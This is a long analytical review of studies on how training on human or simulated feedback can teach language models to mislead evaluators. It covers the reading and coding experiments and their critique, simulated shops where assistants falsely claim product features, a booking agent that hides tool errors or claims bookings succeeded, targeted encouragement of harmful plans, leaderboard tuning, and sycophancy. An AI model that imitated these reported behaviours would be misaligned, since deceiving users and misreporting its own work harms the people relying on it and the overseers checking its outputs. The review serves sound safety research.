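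Their most favourable result has the same gap. At 72% accuracy, the model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers are. If the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, while accuracy improved from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%. Evaluators would be misled less often overall, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a mistake would be. It probably is for a casual question, but someone checking for a rare and serious error might be worse off.

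Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, the reading questions with the general reward model. The objection about missing passages also applies to the task-specific reward model, but they didn't train a corrected version. They explain that their computing budget was limited and that each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

In the programming experiment, about 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input, and each solution was limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have favoured dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. But most descriptions were still complete, and the reward did measure whether the program worked on two inputs. In the version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, they say they would be somewhat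 surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. The programming result is therefore more credible than the reading results, even though it involved only ten evaluators and a hand-written rule in place of a reward model.

### The reply from the original authors

The forum version also included a reply from Wen and colleagues, who described their experiment as a model organism, meaning a system that researchers set up with a fault to study its effects. They said the flaws in the rewards were part of the design, but they had not intended the models to deceive people. They never prompted the models to mislead anyone, trained them on misleading examples, or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argued that using a reward that can be hacked doesn't by itself make the hacking intentional, since learned models of human preferences and automatic scores for summaries can be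 hacked too.

This is a fair point about intention, since a developer who misconfigures a training run can get a misleading model without wanting one. But Wen and colleagues claimed more than an absence of bad intentions. They wrote in the paper that they studied a "standard RLHF pipeline", and they contrasted their work with experiments that used unusual engineering to produce misleading behaviour. Leaving out the text that a question is about is also unusual engineering, whatever the reason for it.

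On the cut passages, they replied that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. They accepted that the leading AI companies might have enough computing power to train on long texts, but thought that many other companies might not. That may well be true of small developers, but a team with little computing power could use shorter passages rather than questions whose answers had mostly been cut off.

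Wen and colleagues defended withholding the passage from the task-specific reward model as a way to simulate hurried people, who can't check a long article for every answer they rate. But hurried people can still check some of it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model had no access to it. The reward model was also trained on verdicts from people with no time limit, who, according to Chandna and colleagues, had help such as a tool that verified quotations. Giving the reward model a few excerpts from the passage, or training it on verdicts made under time pressure, might have simulated a hurried rater more closely.

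Chandna and colleagues also complain that the original paper never mentions these restrictions, which isn't quite right, because a table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's input, although the policy did receive a shortened version, so a reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

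The best evidence for Wen and colleagues is still their control experiment, in which they rewarded true correctness and accuracy rose. It shows that their training procedure could improve the model when the reward contained the right information. They present it as evidence that imperfections in the reward cause models to exploit human weaknesses. But it fits the critics' explanation equally well, because a reward for true correctness supplies the information that a reward model lacks when it isn't given the passage. The control therefore doesn't show whether an imperfect reward model that was given the passage would have led to the same exploitation.

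### What the human measurements still establish

The re-examination doesn't change what the 45 evaluators did. They judged real outputs without knowing which model had produced them, and they accepted many more of the wrong ones when these came from the trained model. They had the relevant material, some practice and a financial reason to be accurate, but they still missed the errors. Training had led the model to produce arguments and programs that misled them, although the training program never received their verdicts. This is much stronger evidence of a judgement error than the few sentences OpenAI published about its grasping robot.

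The reading results no longer show what happens when a developer gives a model enough information to answer correctly and a reward model enough information to detect correct answers. The policy couldn't work out the answer to most of those questions, so better arguments were the easiest way to a higher score. The size of the effect therefore provides little evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that came out before the critique, cites these figures as evidence of a "performance illusion" inherent in standard RLHF, but they can't support a claim that broad.

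Wen and colleagues' results may still be informative about a narrower class of tasks. Developers ask models some questions that the models can't answer, and raters sometimes judge answers without the source that would settle them. When both happen, training can reward a convincing guess. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they regard the underlying risk as plausible, especially for future models. They disagree with Wen and colleagues about how often and how strongly that incentive affects models' behaviour in ordinary training.

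### Later evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with complete passages. In the closest later experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) replaced the human raters with an AI judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The experiment was partly a baseline for testing debate, in which a second player criticises each solution.

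The judge received the whole question and the whole visible solution, so this experiment avoids the main objection to the reading study. The judge was not very good at the task, and got about 66% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the share that were favourable became the reward. Kenton and colleagues had the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

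Training on the judge's approval at first raised the policy's accuracy from slightly below the judge's own to a peak of about 73%. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. With an even weaker judge, the decline began sooner. A model trained on the true answers reached about 77%.

This supports the mechanism that Wen and colleagues proposed, with a much newer model and no missing information. It also suggests that the corrected run by Chandna and colleagues, which was limited in length, doesn't show that further training would be harmless. Accuracy rose overall during that run, despite an early dip, but it also rose at first in the mathematics experiment, before continued training reversed the gain. However, the judge in the mathematics experiment was a fixed AI model, and nobody checked whether people would have accepted the same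 wrong solutions. A person might reject some of them at once, or might learn to recognise the trick after a few examples, which a fixed model can't do.

Evidence on fabricated sources points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models, some trained only to predict text and others trained further to be useful assistants. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the text predictors and 56.7% in the assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the assistants but not in the text predictors. A simple preference model based only on the surface features of citations scored the assistants' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

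The fabricated citations resemble the invented evidence in the reading experiment, and an evaluator who counted sources without checking them would reward them. But Naboulsi concludes only that reward hacking is a possible explanation. A model that has learned to follow instructions will produce citations when asked, whether or not it has real ones. Fabrication was also not concentrated in the kinds of question where the reward-hacking explanation had predicted it. The study compared finished models and never varied the reward, so it can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of the training.

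Preference training may not always make models more convincing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how far people changed their attitudes after exposure to language models at different stages of training. Teaching a model to imitate persuasive text increased the change modestly, by about 0.30 standard deviations. Adding a stage of preference optimisation made no measurable difference (−0.01). The researchers hadn't registered their plan in advance, and changing someone's attitude isn't the same as getting a wrong answer past someone trying to check it. Still, the result suggests that preference training may add little once a model has learned to persuade by imitation.

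## Assistants rated by customers who have not yet seen the result

In the reading and programming studies, evaluators had material that could have exposed a wrong answer. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has no such material, because the product hasn't arrived. The rating therefore depends on what the customer expects from the purchase, and the assistant's words shape that expectation.

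Developers are interested in this kind of feedback. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on it substantially improved an agent's recommendations. The main experiments on the dangers of such training used simulated customers.

### A shop where only the assistant knows the features

For *RLHS*, a team at Princeton University built a simulated shop that offers three versions of a product, such as a television. Each version has a price and eight features, and the assistant's product list marks each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices, so they have to ask the assistant which versions meet their one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution (a very sharp picture).

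After the chat, the customer buys one of the three or nothing. The true reward, which the team calls utility, is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing,
- −1 if the product fails the requirement,
- (lowest price of a suitable product) / (price paid) if it meets the requirement.

In one published conversation, the list included two televisions with 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third, at $1,010, with no resolution specified. If the third is unsuitable, buying the $1,438 television scores 1 and buying the $1,860 one scores 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77. An assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the chat told the customer that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it.

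The training ratings came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. Playing the customer, it read conversations from two competing stores and chose the store with the more satisfactory service. The team collected 10,000 such comparisons to train two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. When the simulated customer gave marks from 1 to 5 instead, its instructions reserved the top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", although it had no way to check accuracy.

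The team compared the simulated customer with real people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model chose the same store as the human majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but a model with a true agreement rate of 75% would still match the majority in all ten about 6% of the time.

Training raised the assistants' ratings but lowered customers' utility. Llama-2-7B trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 for utility and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. Direct Preference Optimization lowered utility less, to −0.51, with an average rating of 0.95. The same pattern appeared when the assistants recommended restaurants and online courses.

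The assistant had all the information it needed to answer correctly, unlike the model in Wen and colleagues' reading study. Only the evaluator lacked the decisive information, so this is an observation error, and the result is deceptive inflation. But the shop is an extreme case, since customers can't read a specification or a review, and the training rewarded only their satisfaction.

### What the assistant claimed before and after training

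In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the claims of the same trained models more closely. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without caring whether it is true. For each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, they made three versions of the assistant's product list, in which the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. A language model then classified the assistant's claims in the resulting 3,600 cases.

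For Llama-3-8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows.

| Feature in the assistant's list | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The figures for Llama-2-7B were similar. When Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had the feature, the claim matched the list about 73% of the time before training but only 39% afterwards. That is little better than the 33% an assistant would get by always claiming the feature was present.

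Liang and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories. For a table with three kinds of fact and three kinds of claim (present, absent or uncertain),

V = √(χ² / 2n),

where n is the number of cases and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if claims had nothing to do with facts. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, so the claims still depended on the facts, but much less than before.

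They also conclude that training increased deception more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. Whether it did depends on how one measures the increase. The odds of a false claim rose more for unspecified features (about 21-fold, versus 16-fold for absent ones), but the percentage of false claims rose more for absent features (nearly sixfold, versus fourfold for unspecified ones).

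Some replies misled the customer without saying anything plainly false. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. The untrained assistant named the two products that had one. The trained assistant recommended a third product, whose filter type the list didn't specify, and called it the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". Liang and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. By their count, it rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shop. In a regression that controlled for three other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 points before training and 0.89 points afterwards.

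These counts are less certain than the figures on false claims, because a language model had to judge whether a reply was misleading. When ten people judged each reply in a separate check, they agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The AI judge matched the majority verdict on paltering 70% of the time.

### The Bullshit Index

A false claim can come from a model that has misread the product list or from one whose reply doesn't depend on what it read. To separate these, Liang and colleagues compare the model's claims with its "beliefs". For each statement, let p be the probability that the model gives to its being true, and let y be 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

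BI = 1 − |r|, with r = [(m₁ − m₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of "true" claims. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable.

Suppose a model's beliefs that four televisions have 8K resolution are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ ≈ 0.354. If it claims 8K for the first two only, m₁ = 0.85, m₀ = 0.15 and q = 0.5. Then r = (0.70 / 0.354) × 0.5 ≈ 0.99, and the index is about 0.01. If it claims 8K for the first and last only, m₁ and m₀ are both 0.5, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it claims 8K for the last two only, which it believes probably lack it, r ≈ −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01. A model that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes therefore gets the same low score as an honest model, and only the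 sign of r distinguishes them.

If the model now claims 8K for the first three televisions, the index is about 0.35, although the claims still follow the beliefs perfectly, with a lower threshold for claiming 8K. A higher index can therefore mean that a model's threshold has dropped, rather than that it has become indifferent to the truth. If the model claims 8K for every television, the index is undefined, because there are no "false" claims to average.

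After the model was trained on customers' ratings, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model often claimed that a product had a feature even when its measured belief in that claim was low. Its beliefs had changed much less than its claims, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth rather than confused about it.

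### How they measured belief

The researchers measured the model's belief with a multiple-choice question. They asked it whether an option had the required feature, told it to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and recorded the probability of each answer.

The question used to measure the model's belief has no option for "the list doesn't say", although the one used to classify the assistant's claims has a third choice for an unspecified feature or an uncertain reply. A measured belief of 50% could therefore come from a model that has correctly read "not specified" or from one that can't interpret the list. The formula also allows only two kinds of claim, and Liang and colleagues don't explain how they counted uncertain ones. They acknowledge that the probability of a single answer may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

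The evidence is clearest for absent features. The product list contained the correct answer, and the model could still often give it when asked directly, which is evidence that training had not destroyed its ability to read the list. This doesn't show that the model consulted the list while writing its sales reply and deliberately contradicted it, because training could have made "yes, it has that" the usual reply to a customer while leaving its answers to differently worded questions mostly unchanged.

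Asking the model directly what it believed may also have worked because nobody had trained it on its answers to that question. If a shop began to reward those answers because customers liked them, they could become as unreliable as the sales replies. The reporter in the diamond vault poses the same risk.

Outside the shop, the index is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues report a value of 0.952 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on questions about products and services with known drawbacks. All the statements tested were true, for example that an investment fund was risky. If the model believed nearly all of them, its beliefs would hardly vary, and the correlation could be close to zero whether or not the model was indifferent to truth. The published correlation of −0.48 also doesn't match the index value, which would require a correlation of about 0.048 or −0.048.

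### Asking for the rating later

*RLHS* proposes collecting the rating after the customer has seen how the purchase turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can harm people, so a language model simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, and the evaluator sees these before giving feedback.

The paper's theory compares two estimates of the customer's utility. The foresight value averages utility over the outcomes the customer expects after the chat, so the assistant can raise it by making the customer more optimistic. The hindsight value averages utility over outcomes from a simulator that isn't given the assistant's advice.

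A customer wants an 8K television and is considering one whose resolution is not specified. Half of such televisions have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. An honest assistant leaves the customer 50% sure that the television has 8K, so the purchase seems to be worth 0. An assistant that falsely claims to know it has 8K leaves the customer 90% sure, so the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Once the outcome is known, the purchase is worth 0 on average whatever the assistant said. If the simulator wrongly puts the share with 8K at 60%, the purchase seems to be worth 0.2 on average whether or not the assistant claims 8K. This error makes buying the television look better than buying nothing.

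Simulated outcomes cover only a limited number of steps. The paper bounds the effect of leaving out everything after step N by

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A television's resolution becomes clear almost at once, but bad advice about a pension could take decades to show.

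In the simulated shop, hindsight raised Llama-2-7B's average utility from −0.71 to 0.18 under reinforcement learning. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, utility was still 0.12. These are large improvements, but customers who bought nothing would have scored 0, so using the assistant was only slightly better than making no purchase. Hindsight also lowered the assistant's average rating from 0.97 to 0.41.

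The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and were allowed to return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

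| Training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The experiment is good evidence that people can fail to notice the assistants' false claims, and that hindsight training produced better advice. The published p-values, some as small as 4 × 10⁻⁸, probably make the result look more certain than it is, because the 200 participants responded to replies prepared in advance for only ten scenarios.

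The first ratings also raise a doubt about the simulated customer. The two assistants' average ratings differ by 0.05 points, about a third of the standard error, so people had no clear preference for either before they knew the outcome. If they had supplied the training feedback, they would have given neither assistant much advantage. The team also didn't test the untrained model on people, so the study doesn't show that training on immediate ratings raised human approval.

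The hindsight method can fail to correct a smaller fault because, in its basic form, the evaluator learns about the product the customer bought but not about the alternatives. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models certainly had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained assistant said the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and would have found nothing wrong, despite paying $180 more than necessary. The paper describes this as withholding information, although the assistant's statement was false. A fuller version of the method, which reveals the facts about every product, would expose the error.

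### The booking assistant that claims success

Lang and colleagues' analysis of the software installer excluded agents that describe their own results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained such an agent in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). A user asks it to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool it calls returns an error. The user can't see the tool or the error, only what the agent writes next.

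The users were simulated here too, by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to the team's post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, this model rated replies from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale. The best-rated conversations served as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones. An algorithm that needs only these two labels then adjusted the assistant, which produced new conversations for the next round.

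Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the booking error. Although the assistant started as a safety-trained model, it learned within a few rounds to hide the failure. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea, for instance because of the weather in New York.

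Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The assistant no longer learned to falsely claim that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users who rated the assistant later would probably notice the false confirmation, because no ticket would have arrived. They might not notice the discouragement, because a user who has decided to stay home may never learn that the booking failed.

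In another task, simulated users wanted encouragement for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Only some rewarded it, and the prompt contained clues about which ones. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxic language and excessive agreement showed no difference between this model and the original. The training rewards fully explain this targeting, so it is weak evidence of an intention to deceive.

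The booking result depends on how the simulated users react to bad news. A real traveller might be grateful to hear at once that a booking had failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experiments with real users, which they say would be costly and might be unethical. They argue that the booking case doesn't require unusually gullible people, because no user can see the tool's error message. That supports the claim that users could be misled, but it doesn't show how often they would rate an honest report poorly.

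### A study that found no rise in fake compliance

Some measures of dishonesty don't go up with preference training. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that respond to a dangerous request with instructions that look harmful but don't work. They gave models a harmful request and three options, with an example of each: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply. They then measured how often a model chose to pretend.

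To test whether preference training causes models to pretend, researchers compared published versions of two models, Tülu 3 and MiroThinker, from before and after Direct Preference Optimization. The earlier versions, which had learned only by imitating examples, pretended slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result doesn't contradict the marketplace studies, because they measure different behaviour. In those studies, the assistant makes a false claim to a customer who asks an honest question, and similar claims earned good ratings in training. The fake-compliance test gives the model an explicit option to deceive someone seeking dangerous information. A higher score might even mean that a model is keeping such information from people who would misuse it. Panfilov and colleagues also found no relationship between faking and a separate measure of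 models' general tendency to lie, so the faking rate is a poor guide to what a model would tell a shopper.

Their comparison does count against the broader claim that preference training makes models more willing to deceive regardless of what the ratings reward. But it covers only two models, and there could still be a moderate effect even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A closer comparison would test both versions of Tülu 3 on a task like the marketplace, where customers ask about features they can't check.

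## Chatbots and agents in public use

Outsiders can watch how people respond to a public chatbot, but they rarely learn which training signal produced its behaviour. Voting sites offer the most open data. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors compare two replies and vote without knowing which models wrote them. The site ranks models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these votes, and Wen and colleagues used votes from the site to train one of their reward models. A high ranking brings publicity, so developers have a reason to seek votes as well as quality.

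### The Llama 4 model that people could not download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model, and promoted its second place on Chatbot Arena. A different version, which Meta called an "experimental chat version", had earned that ranking. Malik (2025) reported in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* that Meta had optimised this version for conversation.

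LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised "to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often used emoticons. The standard version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

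Ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly the same score. The standard model also did respectably on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Still, voters clearly preferred the customised version.

The public statements don't explain how Meta achieved this. It may have trained the model on votes, changed its instructions or picked the most popular of several versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release, and that the site let developers withhold the scores of variants they didn't release.

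Picking the best of many variants can raise a score by luck. If 27 equally good variants each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the top one will appear about 20 points better than it is. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the actual effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of contests against an equally good model. It also argues that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

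That answers the objection about luck, but new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from appearance. If one variant wins because voters like its cheerful tone, the next 3,000 voters will probably like it too. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvement in the model, which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. Raising that data's share of the training set from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores this test, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the trained model. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several critics worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models in the ranking.

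### Taking length and formatting out of the vote

Eight months before the dispute, the site's organisers had tried to measure how much appearance affects votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the probability of model A beating model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)]).

Here s is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two replies on one feature of style, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The difference in length is

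z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which the analysts then rescaled so that the features could be compared. Before rescaling, 520 words against 500 gives 0.02, and 40 words against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 words both times. A regression finds the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most probable.

The weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling, a reply one unit longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because longer replies tend to contain more lists.

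These modest weights were enough to reorder a close ranking.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The same adjustment moved Meta's experimental model from second to fifth. So length and formatting explain part of its success, but much of the gap between it and the standard version, which ranked 32nd, remains.

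Tone may account for some of the rest. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each reply, then added tone and emoji to the regression. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Meta's experimental model fell further after this adjustment. The weight for emoji was almost zero (−0.004), so the emoji that observers noticed in the model's replies probably did not win the votes.

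None of these regressions measures whether a reply is correct. LMSYS warns that length and quality may go together, for example when a model writes out the reasoning that leads to a right answer. The regression would then attribute votes to length when people were voting for the reasoning, and the adjusted ranking would place a model that explains its answers too low. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality. The votes show that people prefer certain styles, but not how often style leads them to choose a wrong answer.

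### What voters notice

Voters' mistakes are easier to see with citations, because a researcher can check whether a source supports the claim attached to it. *Search Arena* (2025) checked this for votes on chatbots that search the web. Citations that supported the claim raised a reply's chances of winning the vote (weight 0.29), and irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded replies for citing sources without checking what the sources said.

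In two studies of scientific questions, voters were more careful. On the voting site described in *SciArena* (2025), people clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and length had a weight of only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked replies down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. But readers can spot such a mismatch without opening any sources, and length still had a large effect on the win rate.

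Tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution. Paid raters marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The raters missed many errors, especially in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' check found fewer.

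Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and the overall quality that raters gave it. They note that the causation could go in either direction, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2, the one model in this comparison known to have had extensive RLHF, was more assertive than other models of equal rated quality. This is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because the models differed in many other ways.

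A later experiment separates tone from content more cleanly. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI verdict on a moral situation, with an explanation that often contained a deliberate error. They assigned the tone at random and varied it by swapping words such as "perhaps" and "clearly". A confident tone multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.61 (exp(−0.49)), which would lower a 50% chance of reporting it to about 38%.

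The confident tone did not make people agree with the verdict more or trust the system more. If confidence only makes people less watchful, training on their approval would not directly make answers sound more confident, although errors in confident answers would go uncorrected more often. Moral verdicts may be a special case, because people often hold a view before they read the explanation.

The kind of error mattered more than the tone. People reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. The trained model in the reading experiment also misled its evaluator about the Belphins by omission.

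### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model agreed with users too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company said that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies. This is a rare case of a developer naming user ratings as a probable cause of a fault in a public product, but OpenAI's account doesn't isolate their effect, because the company thought that each change might have contributed.

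### How a preference for agreement grows in training

A developer could isolate that effect by comparing the scores that a reward model gives to agreement and to correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what should follow. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a model does this in a share p of its answers before training. In the notation used earlier for the drift penalty β, the ideal result of training changes that share by

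p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is greater than m₀, and less common if it is smaller.

For the polished wrong answer in the worked example, p was 0.5, m₁ was 1.5^10 ≈ 57.7 and m₀ was 1. The formula gives an increase of 48 percentage points, from 50% to 98%, as before. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the model is already confident of the truth, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to amplify. How close to zero it has to be depends on the penalty. With the same scores, a wrong answer that starts at 1% still rises to about 37%.

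They also trace the difference in scores to the raters. Each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer has certain odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, it scores agreement higher on average whenever the logarithm of these odds, averaged over all pairs, is positive.

Counting how often agreement wins can therefore mislead. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer nine of these to the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that they prefer it only 5% of the time. The average is

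[9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + ln(0.05/0.95)] / 10 ≈ −0.11,

so the reward model favours the correction on average, and light training makes agreement rarer. Heavy training has the opposite effect. At β = 0.1, the crude answer practically disappears, the other nine multiply their odds against the correction by about 7.4, and agreement spreads. A short test run could thus suggest that a reward signal discourages flattery when a longer run would encourage it.

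Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief. They added a hint of the belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, picking from more candidates increased agreement on these questions and reduced it on the others.

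This is good evidence that reward models can push a chatbot toward flattery on a substantial minority of questions, while pushing it toward the truth on most. It doesn't show that raters are to blame. The experiment measured the scores of finished reward models, which might favour agreement where the original raters would not. Shapira and colleagues' argument linking raters' judgements to reward scores assumes unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model, and so excludes such errors.

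Some researchers conjecture, without testing it, that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt does the rating, because that person may believe any mistake it contains. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from the people who wrote the prompts. Hired raters who judge other people's conversations may have less of this bias.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

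Raters may also not know their own judgements well. In *choice blindness*, a person doesn't notice that an experimenter has secretly replaced their choice with the option they rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on 50 people recruited online, who compared pairs of AI replies as raters do for RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed one reply labelled as the participant's choice and asked why they had chosen it. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, this was the reply they had rejected.

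Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had preferred a reply explaining that "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that a plausible written reason is poor evidence of a careful choice, so a developer can't rely on such reasons to check ratings. It doesn't show that 91% of ratings are wrong, because the participants had already made their choice before the replies were swapped, and nobody secretly swaps replies in ordinary rating work. In about a third of the swaps, the reasons people gave fitted the reply they had originally chosen, so some of them remembered it without objecting to the page. The new page also showed only one reply, which made comparison harder.

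Wu then asked how much damage unreliable ratings would do. He swapped the preferred and rejected answers in part of a large published set of ratings and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, it took 33%. Smaller amounts of swapping hardly changed the result of a standard check, which measures how accurately a model predicts people's choices. With 10% of the pairs swapped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

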